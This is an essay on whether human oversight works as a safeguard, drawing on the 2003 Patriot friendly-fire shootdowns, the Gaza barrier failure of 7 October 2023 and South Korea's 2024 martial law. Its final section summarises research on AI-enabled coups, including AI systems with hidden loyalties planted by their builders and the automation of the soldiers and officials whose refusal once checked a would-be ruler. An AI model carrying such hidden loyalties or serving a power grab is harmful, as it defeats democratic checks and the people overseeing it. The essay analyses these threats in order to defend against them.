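During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart, killing three airmen. The crews had about a minute at most to discover that they had the wrong target, far less than the months Fargo police had to realise they had the wrong woman.

### What the crew could approve or stop

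A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, a van with two people inside. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it by how it flies. The crew see the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery can also send a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF).

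John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the human is on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

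The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the official guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley writes that the Army came home complacent and relied on automatic mode from then on.

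### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough that the descending Tornado met them.

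A reply to the IFF signal would have prevented the mistake. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but the aircraft did not reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF unit, Mode 1 would have failed too.

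The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the process, but even a minute left little time to consult headquarters. If a question took 15 seconds to reach the nearby battery and another 15 to be passed on to headquarters, and the answer took as long to return, the exchange would use the whole minute and leave headquarters no time to look anything up.

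The crew fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's use of automatic mode, but the ministry says the Patriot crew decided to launch at the Tornado. If the ministry is right, the safeguard of a human decision was in place, and it failed because the crew believed the symbol on their display.

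### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the batteries could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when radar interference produced a false track that the Patriot system classified as a ballistic missile. Two batteries reported an incoming missile, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC story. The second report may have looked like confirmation, but it would have added little evidence if the same interference had affected both radars.

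In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order took the launchers out of standby, and the system fired. There was no ballistic missile to find, so the interceptor's seeker locked on to White's jet. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

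Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News Clone, gives a different impression. It states that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status and that the command centre "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, which suggests that the director did intend to fire. It does not explain the misidentification. White's IFF might not have helped even if it was working, because the crews were reacting to a missile track and not to his aircraft.

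An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. According to White's father, White radioed that he had seen the launch, and the missiles hit him less than ten seconds later. In that time the director would have had to realise that the track was false and get an abort order to the battery. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

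### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot was good at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did too.

But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace as those nine missiles. Patriots wrongly fired on two, or one in 20,500, so a crew could reasonably believe that the system almost never fired on a friendly aircraft. Yet of the 11 targets that US Patriots engaged, two were friendly, or 18%. The second figure matters to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm. Real missiles were so rare that even a tiny error rate produced a large share of false targets.

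The board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack but not to Iraq. It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems did not share information well. It recommended fixing the IFF, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control.

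Hawley traces the trust to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the developers did not fully fix the problem. Crew training omitted the warnings and consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. After the war, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

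Hawley thinks that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that with a poorly trained crew such a system is in effect fully automatic. He had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. Ding (2024) puts more weight on procurement, arguing that the software choices of senior officials and contractors were central to the risk. The two explanations are compatible, since better training would have had to cover faults that the developers had left in the software.

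The Army now trains crews to question the system's classifications, and the training includes incidents like those of 2003. But when Hawley's team observed a test of upgraded software in 2006, shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still frequent in the simulated battles. In 2017 he reported that they still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Was the human on the loop a safeguard?

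The two cases satisfy some of the six conditions for an override path, but not the ones that come first:

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Failed: the silent IFF fitted a missile | Failed: the false track looked real |
| Understanding | Failed: no wider picture, little training on false alarms | Failed: interference unrecognised and, on Hawley's account, "ready" misunderstood |
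| Authority | Held: the crew could wait | Held: the director could wait or abort |
| Time | Doubtful: a minute at most | Doubtful before launch, very short after it |
| A working channel | Held for stopping a shot, weak for checking one | On Hawley's account, the order did more than the director intended |
| Enough people | Held for operating the battery | Held for operating the battery |

In both cases people could have prevented the shot but had no good reason to. Standby was a sensible idea because it restored a human decision before the weapon fired, but the same switch both prepared the system to fire and permitted it to fire. A separate "fire" command would have let the director prepare without shooting.

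These cases do not show how often supervision worked. If a crew correctly held fire, there would have been no shootdown for a board of inquiry to investigate, and there is no public count of such decisions.

### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. As quoted by FAS, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The Patriot appears to meet this definition when it operates in automatic mode.

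The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons must undergo rigorous testing and stay within the commander's intended limits of time and place. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing.

That last rule would probably not have saved either aircraft. It works only when the weapon can detect that it has exceeded its limits, and the Tornado met every criterion in the computer. The testing rule is more promising, although Patriot's tests found the misclassification problem and the Army still used the system in the war. Hawley is also sceptical of the "positive human control" already required of air-defence systems, which in practice could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

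A January 2023 revision of the Pentagon's policy added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee reviews, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the policy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not reveal which weapons had gone through review.

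On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum also requires annual reviews to keep up with AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warned against a rapid rewrite that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

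### Can fast defence wait for approval?

Some members of Congress want to limit autonomous weapons by law. A Senate committee approved draft rules in 2026, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. One reason to prefer a law is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, as the 2026 order shows.

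The military argues that more autonomy would let it act faster. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions AI starting actions while people monitor it, and states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also quotes a Pentagon official who insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

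Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts the argument about speed for attacks by many missiles at once. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, he can approve only six shots, and the battery does not fire at the other six missiles. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. The crews had little time for each decision, but they did not face a constant stream of decisions.

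After White's death, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, banned crews from firing them without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Crews launched no more Patriots in the war, but luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

Human approval can also fail when people rely on faulty identification equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Navy investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, not an automatic launch. But they also found that the sailors on watch did not know the ship's identification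 friend or foe (IFF) system was failing, and Navy officials said related software faults affected other ships.

Requiring only a person's approval by law would therefore be too slow for some missile attacks and too weak a safeguard in cases like the Tornado. It would be more useful to require a second, different kind of sensor to confirm the target before a weapon fires automatically. Computers could compare the tracks faster than a person could, and a false track caused by interference with one type of radar would be less likely to pass. The Defense Science Board found that the Army's air-defence systems lacked the links to match one another's tracks, so the Army could not have met such a rule in 2003.

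## The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

The soldiers who watched Israel's border with the Gaza Strip on 7 October 2023 faced a real attack, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who wrongly believed that missiles were coming at them. Hamas, the armed group that controlled the strip, led the attackers. They targeted both the soldiers' equipment and the rooms they worked in. About 1,200 people died in Israel and the attackers took some 240 hostages, according to PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, a joint investigation with The Washington Post. A long and far deadlier war in Gaza followed.

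### Guns with soldiers at the controls

Israel finished the barrier in December 2021. It is 64 kilometres long and combines a fence about six metres high with an underground concrete wall against tunnels. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* puts the cost at 3.5 billion shekels, most of it for the underground part. The attackers went through the fence, which had cost less.

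Surveillance towers along the fence carry cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and the manufacturer claims they can spot a person almost ten kilometres away. Seven balloons with cameras monitor trouble spots. Other towers, a few hundred metres apart, carry heavy machine guns and are nicknamed "sees-fires". The towers send their pictures to control rooms inside Israel.

When a sensor raises an alert, a soldier in a control room looks at the camera picture, decides whether to shoot, and fires the gun by remote control. Rotem Horowitz, who spent two years watching the camera feeds, told PBS that operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before they acted, and that they usually fired near people to scare them away from the fence. If the operator leaves her desk or the link breaks, the gun does not fire. This protects a farmer who has come too close to the fence, but it leaves the villages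 behind it undefended.

An NPR reporter visited one of these rooms, at the Nahal Oz base, for Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video*. Each operator watched three screens with five views on each. If she saw someone too close to the fence, she marked the spot on a shared map, which set off a siren and sent the position to commanders or to soldiers in the field. The same room controlled the camera and the machine gun at a border post a couple of miles away.

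The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* describes the modest purpose of the fence itself, which was to mark the border, delay intruders and warn of them. A delay is useful only if soldiers arrive before the intruders get through.

### Losing sight, contact and fire together

In the first minutes of the assault, the attackers targeted the army's ability to see, communicate and shoot. Page (2025), in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*, concludes from open sources that damage to observation and communication towers prevented warnings from effectively reaching the border defences. The damage also disabled the sensors and remote guns in some towers.

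PBS found that three of the seven balloons were already out of service that morning, and operators had complained about the balloons' quality for years. Globes reports that "all three" balloons, possibly the same three, had stopped working weeks earlier and that repairs were to wait until after the holidays.

Such a combination would almost never happen by chance. Suppose the cameras, communications and guns on one stretch of fence each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. That calculation does not apply during an attack, because the attackers choose when each part fails. They are trying to cause a common-mode failure, and a good maintenance record is no evidence that they won't succeed.

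Dany Tirza, who used to run the Israeli military's fence administration, told PBS that the command system for the whole area depended on one control system, which the attackers cut. As a result, he said, nobody on the ground could tell helicopter pilots where each side's forces were, so the helicopters came but could not shoot.

He is probably right about the weakness, but the system did not fail everywhere. Video from a tower near Kissufim shows its gun firing at a group of attackers approaching the fence. Elsewhere that day, an operator used a remote-controlled machine gun to stop attackers escaping in a stolen army vehicle, according to Ynetnews' *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists* (the IDF is the Israeli army). PBS verified attacks on at least two gun towers but could not tell from the video how badly the towers were damaged. The operators at Nahal Oz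 kept reporting by radio for more than half an hour.

The helicopters' trouble had other causes. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the air force had no plan for repelling a mass ground assault. The army's report found that aircrews had great difficulty telling soldiers, civilians and attackers apart, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. A second control system would have helped aircrews distinguish them only if someone on the ground knew where each group was.

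Even undamaged guns would have faced far more crossings than the army had planned for. Zitun reports that Southern Command's worst case before the war was about 70 attackers crossing at two places, while DW reports that planners expected a ground invasion from up to eight points. Early official accounts put the number of breaches at about 30, but the army later counted 114, with some 5,500 infiltrators, according to JNS.

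On those figures, Southern Command's worst case allowed for 35 attackers at each crossing, and the real average was about 48. Its estimate of group size was therefore fairly close, but it underestimated the number of crossings by a factor of 57. The average of 48 is rough, since later waves could use holes that the first had made and some attackers came by sea or air. Still, it suggests that the operators' main problem was how many places they had to watch and defend at once.

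Senior commanders also took a long time to see how bad things were. According to FDD (2025), the army's investigation found that the chain of command in the southern Gaza brigade was "severely disrupted", so the general staff could not form an accurate picture. The army learned only later that its Gaza Division had not functioned as a fighting command for several hours. Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should make their failures obvious also applies to headquarters, so if a division stops reporting, its superiors should treat the silence as an alarm.

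### The fallback at Nahal Oz

At Nahal Oz, headquarters did know. Because the base kept reporting, it received more air strikes than any other place that morning, according to Shoval (2025), in *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate*. The army's inquiry into the base gives the fullest public picture of what people could do once the barrier had failed. This timeline combines Shoval's account of it with the one in Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*:

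| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:29 a.m. | Rocket fire begins and soldiers run to the shelters |
| 6:31 | An operator reports the first attackers before they breach the fence |
| 6:38 | Another reports a large breach about a kilometre from the base |
| 6:42 | The operators' commander tells all forces where the attackers and the Israeli units are |
| 6:45 | About 65 attackers have reached the base |
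| 7:08 | Attackers near the control room and the operators begin to leave their posts |
| About noon | Fire breaks out in the command post, where operators and officers are sheltering |
| 1:30 p.m. | The first outside reinforcements begin to arrive |

Unlike the Patriot crews, the operators noticed the attack, understood it and reported it. But the base had almost nobody ready to act on their reports. Of the 162 soldiers there, 81 were combat troops and 91 had weapons. One sentry guarded against outside attack, while a few others watched internal areas, mainly to prevent theft. The standby unit for the entire base was a platoon commander and three soldiers. The machine guns for the watchtowers were locked in storage.

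If all 81 combat soldiers had been in position with their weapons at 6:45, they would have outnumbered the first wave of about 65 attackers. Instead, some were on patrol and others were in shelters, because running to a shelter was the only procedure they had learned. The army's code for rocket fire, "purple rain", had once meant taking up positions in case a ground assault followed, but by 2023 it mostly meant taking cover. Two tank crews who did get moving killed several attackers and then drove on towards the border, as their training required.

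Four months earlier, a brigade drill had simulated a raid on a nearby outpost, but nobody had practised for an attack on the Nahal Oz base itself, and standing orders contained no plan for defending it against a ground raid. The soldiers there came from several units and did not know each other. Investigators needed four months to establish who had been at the base at 6:29, so a commander that morning could hardly have known how many people he had.

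The operators were the staff left after automation, and they worked in an exposed place. The army expected them to watch the fence, fire the guns and direct other soldiers, but not to defend their own room. It had protected the command post only against rockets and mortars, and had supplied a fire extinguisher. In the women's shelter, 31 soldiers had six weapons between them, and one of the six armed women had no training in using hers. The attack that made the remote guns necessary could therefore also reach the people who fired them. Officers at a jail with a broken control panel can still walk to the doors, but at Nahal Oz one ground assault threatened both the control room and the people who would have had to take over if it failed.

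This fallback also had to last much longer than it could. The defensive line gave way about 40 minutes after the first rockets, and outside help took seven hours to arrive. Fifty-three soldiers died, 16 of them operators, and the attackers kidnapped ten more. Fifteen of the 53 died in the burning command post.

Accounts differ on some of these figures. JNS reports 90 armed soldiers instead of 91, and Israel National News reports that the rescuers arrived at 2 p.m. Fabian's earlier report, *Many IDF posts on Gaza border failed inspections*, puts the dead at 66, but the inquiry's count of 53 is later and more likely to be right. None of these differences affects the finding that the base was unprepared.

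The Yiftach base, also less than a kilometre from the border, held out with mostly support troops, including drivers and cooks. Nine soldiers died there. About 30 attackers got into Yiftach, compared with about 250 at Nahal Oz, so better discipline may not be the reason it held, even though it was the only base in the Gaza Division to pass a surprise inspection three days before the attack. When ten combat engineers at Yiftach heard a call for everyone with a weapon to come to the gate, most stayed in their shelter.

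### Did the technology thin out the troops?

Within a month of the attack, Globes argued that Israel had replaced soldiers with cameras. Avner Barnea, a former senior officer in the Shin Bet security service, told the newspaper that anyone who believes a fence will stop every relevant threat will think half a battalion on standby is enough. He said nobody had asked what the backup would be if the technology collapsed.

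The army's own investigation supports much of this. According to Zitun, it found that confidence in the barrier had led to fewer troops along the border. Army Radio's summary, reported by TRT World, also blames over-reliance on the barrier while the army weakened its border defence. Israel Noticias, a minor outlet, reports that 767 soldiers were on the border when the attack began. If that is right, there were about 12 per kilometre.

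According to Globes, the army reduced the guard on border communities after the 2014 war, two years before Israel decided to build the new barrier. The barrier therefore cannot have caused the first cuts, though it may have made it easier to remove the remaining soldiers.

Weekend leave is a simpler explanation for part of the shortage. Under a general staff policy, the army cut its combat forces by about half at weekends so that soldiers could go home, assuming that attackers would strike on weekdays. The 162 people at Nahal Oz were about half the weekday number. Twice as many people would have given commanders more options, but the watchtowers would still have lacked machine guns. The failed inspection also suggests that weekend leave was not the only problem. It took place on a Wednesday, though in a holiday week, and the inspectors still got into the base's war rooms and took the keys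 to the armoury.

According to Zitun, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the army in the summer of 2023 to concentrate on Iran, the West Bank and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and to keep the Gaza front calm. It is unclear how many soldiers the army moved as a result. JNS reports that Nahal Oz, which was meant to be a forward post, functioned as a rear one amid financial constraints.

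Commanders might have reversed these decisions if they had believed the warnings. Military intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022, and a senior officer ordered preparations based on it that July, but they were never made. Some Hamas training was visible on social media, but analysts dismissed it as exercises or theory. The surveillance soldiers raised the alarm before the war and again on the morning of 7 October, but went unheeded, according to Israel National News' *3 years after 10/7* (2026). Although operators had the authority to fire a gun, they could not recall a battalion from leave.

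Giora Eiland, a former head of the army's planning division, told Globes that even if officers put the likelihood of an attack at 10% on the Friday night, they should also have considered how bad it would be and how little effort it would take to prepare. Waking the troops at 4 a.m. and putting them in position would have been unnecessary nine times out of ten, but it required no reservists or cabinet meeting.

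Reliance on technology therefore contributed to the thin staffing but did not cause it alone. The belief that Hamas was deterred did more damage, because it made the barrier seem adequate without more soldiers. Tirza said that Israel had built the fence to stop one, two or three people, not an army. Such a barrier can reduce the number of soldiers needed on ordinary days if the army keeps enough of them nearby for a larger attack. The soldiers who were at Nahal Oz also lacked orders, practice and heavy weapons, problems that had little to do with cameras. Investigators told Shoval that the base had failed on the army's most basic principles.

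These findings come mostly from the army's own investigations. Ynetnews reported that a later review rated only nine of the army's inquiries thorough and reliable. The nine included the inquiry into the defensive concept along the Gaza border, but the inquiry into the army's view of Hamas was only partial. The evidence on the barrier may therefore be more reliable than the evidence on the beliefs behind it.

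### What Israel has changed

The largest change is in the number and position of troops. The army now controls about 64% of the Gaza Strip, with two divisions and some 30 outposts, so attackers would meet soldiers before they reached the fence, according to Ynetnews' *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say*. Across all fronts, the army has added about 30 battalions and extended mandatory service to 32 months. Yehoshua (2026), in *This is the most important lesson the IDF learned from October 7*, says the army aims to be able to fight through a surprise as well as prevent one. But this fallback requires Israel to occupy most of Gaza, and Ynetnews questions how long the army can hold the territory and at what cost.

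Operators are getting weapons training and new procedures for an attack on their base. In the Gaza sector, they no longer serve on the front line as an isolated unit. Israel National News reports that the army has moved some control rooms farther from the border and intends to fortify or relocate the others, but that some had no fortification as of October 2026. Distance makes it harder for one ground assault to reach both the fence and the operators, but it also makes the operators more dependent on the communications link. A relocated room therefore needs a second link even more than Nahal Oz did.

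Progress on backup communications is harder to judge. JNS's *3 years after Oct. 7, Israel has overhauled the defense of Gaza* reports that border communities now have regional command centres with round-the-clock staff, camera feeds and channels for calling in responders. Local security squads train eight times a year instead of twice. The centres give villages another way to call for help, but they do not give the army a backup way to control its towers and guns. The army also plans a more advanced version of the "sees-fires" guns and a new system for processing field information. Neither would help operators who had lost contact with the towers unless it came with a separate link to them.

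Work on the barrier itself began in November 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that the defence ministry is reinforcing the gates, adding secured openings so that troops can cross quickly, and installing defences against low-flying drones. It is also preparing for better early-warning sensors. Before the 2023 attack, Hamas tested explosives on the fence, but Southern Command did not pass the details to the ministry's border directorate, which now runs the upgrade. Better sensors will not solve that problem unless the army shares what they detect.

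## South Korea's martial law of 2024 and the power to refuse orders

On the night of 3 December 2024, soldiers and police in Seoul helped protect South Korea's constitution, partly by acting slowly. Personnel are a safeguard when they can take over a machine's work, such as opening cells by key, and also when they can refuse or delay an unlawful order. In the second case, someone near the bottom of a working chain of command overrules it.

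### The night of 3–4 December

President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, was in a standoff with the liberal opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. He called his opponents "anti-state" forces and declared martial law on late-night television. The constitution lets a president declare martial law but requires him to lift it if a majority of all Assembly members, 151 of 300, demands it.

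| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 11 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:50 p.m. | The first special forces helicopters land in the Assembly grounds |
| 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 1 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts it |

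The Constitutional Court described the orders behind these events in its judgment of 4 April 2025, which removed Yoon from office (English version in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). Yoon told the defence minister to send troops to the Assembly. He then told commanders, including the head of the army's special forces, to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, because there did not yet seem to be enough members for a vote. He phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief closed the Assembly to everyone. The defence minister had military counterintelligence look for 14 people, including the speaker and party leaders, in case he wanted them arrested. The court rejected Yoon's claim that the troops were there to keep order.

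The police and soldiers obeyed some of their orders. Police shut the Assembly's gates, let members through for about half an hour, and shut the gates again after the decree. Some members climbed the fence and others never got in. Inside, Assembly staff blocked the corridors with furniture. The soldiers did not open fire, reach the chamber or arrest any members. The vote would have failed if the police had kept out another 40 of the 190 members who voted.

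### Slow compliance

The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. It therefore gave Yoon no credit for how soon martial law ended. The court did not try to determine how much the crowd and the troops each contributed, and probably nobody could, because the crowd itself gave soldiers a reason to hesitate.

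Testimony from two colonels in the army's Capital Defence Command shows how officers can weaken orders as they pass down the chain of command. Cho Sung-hyun told the Constitutional Court that his commander had ordered him to go into the Assembly and bring out its members. He told the units following him not to cross the bridge that leads there. Kim Moon-sang, who controlled military flights over central Seoul, testified that he had held back the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. This delayed them by about 40 minutes. The helicopters landed a little over an hour before the vote. Without the delay, the soldiers would have had nearly two hours.

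Cho understood what his order meant and decided not to carry it out in full. Kim was following an ordinary procedure and did not need to know that the flight was part of an attack on the Assembly. Commanders had also told many of the soldiers on the ground almost nothing before they set off. The events of that night are therefore good evidence that obedience was incomplete, but weaker evidence that most troops judged their orders unlawful.

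Moving slowly is also safer for a soldier than openly refusing an order. If he refuses, he risks prison should the leader win, but he can explain a delay by saying he couldn't find the right door in the dark.

### The criminal cases

In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and the appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026).

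A shorter sentence is already final. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that the court upheld a seven-year term in July. Yoon had violated cabinet members' right to deliberate before the declaration, falsified and later destroyed the official proclamation, and used presidential security forces to resist his own arrest. (KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* gives the term as eight years, but reports from the day of the ruling give seven.)

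A trial court sentenced Han Duck-soo, then prime minister, to 23 years in prison, and an appeals court reduced this to 15. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by nine votes to three that prosecutors had not proved he meant to help Yoon when he proposed a cabinet meeting before the declaration. It did not overturn other findings, including that he had discussed cutting off power and water to media critical of the government. Han remains in custody while the Seoul High Court reconsiders the case.

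The judges also disagreed about how much resistance the law demands. The trial court held that Han, as the second most powerful person in the government, had a duty to stop martial law and could be guilty for failing to. The appeals court did not accept that his inaction over the cabinet meeting was a separate crime, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. Punishing every official who failed to stop a coup would give officials a strong reason to resist, but it would also punish those who had no realistic way to stop it.

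### When security forces refuse, and when they don't

South Korea's history shows the risk of relying on soldiers' consciences. Soldiers who are free to disobey a president can use that freedom to replace him, and generals seized power in 1961 and again in 1979. In May 1980, during an earlier period of martial law, paratroopers killed demonstrators in Gwangju.

People who can refuse orders can also obstruct the law. In early January 2025, a month after the troops had held back at the Assembly, Yoon's security service obeyed his unlawful order to block investigators who came to his residence with a lawful court warrant. When the investigators returned on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators detained Yoon.

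Research on defection suggests why soldiers obey orders in some cases and refuse them in others. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. One reason they give is that soldiers are more likely to change sides when the crowd is large, unarmed and varied enough to include people like their own families. But non-violent movements may also be more likely to arise where governments are already weak, so the comparison does not prove that non-violence caused the difference.

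How a government chooses its officers also affects whether they refuse orders. In a 2012 article on the Arab uprisings, Eva Bellin contrasted Tunisia, whose professional army would not shoot to save the president, with Syria, where many officers had ties of family or sect to the ruler and the army did shoot. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) adds a more self-interested motive. It treats a coup as a coordination problem in which officers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so they watch for signs of which side will win.

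All three accounts fit Seoul fairly well. There was a crowd outside, the army had spent decades under elected governments, and the live broadcast of members voting clearly showed that Yoon was losing. We can't tell from one night which of these mattered most. But each works by influencing a person, so none would slow down a machine that had received the order.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

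Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute, develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson also discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that a leader cannot seize or hold a country alone. He needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to make arrests and officials to keep the government running, and enough of them can stop him by staying at home. If AI systems and robots could do that work, he would no longer need these people's consent.

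They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace staff with systems that obey him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a loyalty that stays hidden until after the army has bought them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover or break into military networks. As remedies, they favour systems that refuse to help with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful AI for more than one institution.

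*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) makes a similar argument and extends it to the economy. A dictator also needs people to go to work, so a general strike can make a coup less rewarding. Automating ordinary jobs would also weaken the threat of a strike.

Both arguments are about systems more capable than anything used in Seoul, where everyone who entered the Assembly was human. Clearing a building full of barricades and angry people is also harder for a robot than reading intercepted messages. But the check of human refusal can weaken long before machines replace every soldier, because each task that needs fewer people leaves a leader with fewer to persuade. Software could have searched for the 14 people on the defence minister's list without an intelligence officer's help. One operator with a remote-controlled gun can cover ground that once needed a patrol, and one officer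 at a control panel can lock hundreds of people in.

### Why keeping a few people may not be enough

An obvious answer is to keep some humans in the chain. If ten people each have to take part in an operation, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the probability that all ten comply is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The operation would fail about two times in three. However, this depends on assumptions that a leader can undermine.

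He can choose the ten, and finding ten loyalists is much easier than finding ten thousand. If each has only a 1% chance of refusing, the probability that all of them comply rises to about 90%.

He can also bypass anyone who objects. If any one of the ten could carry out the order alone, stopping it would require all ten to refuse. With the original 10% chance of each person refusing, that would happen once in ten billion attempts.

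Isolation makes refusal less likely too. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. In another version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. These were civilians in a laboratory, but the result suggests that a lone operator in a locked room is more likely to obey than a soldier who can see his friends hanging back.

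Yoon's cabinet shows how this can work in a small group. According to Kim's report, Yoon called 11 members to his office, and several testified that he told them of his decision instead of asking for their views. He called nine others too late or not at all. The Supreme Court noted that he went ahead as soon as he had a quorum. Senior officials were required to consider martial law before he declared it, but in practice their presence gave the declaration a look of legality.

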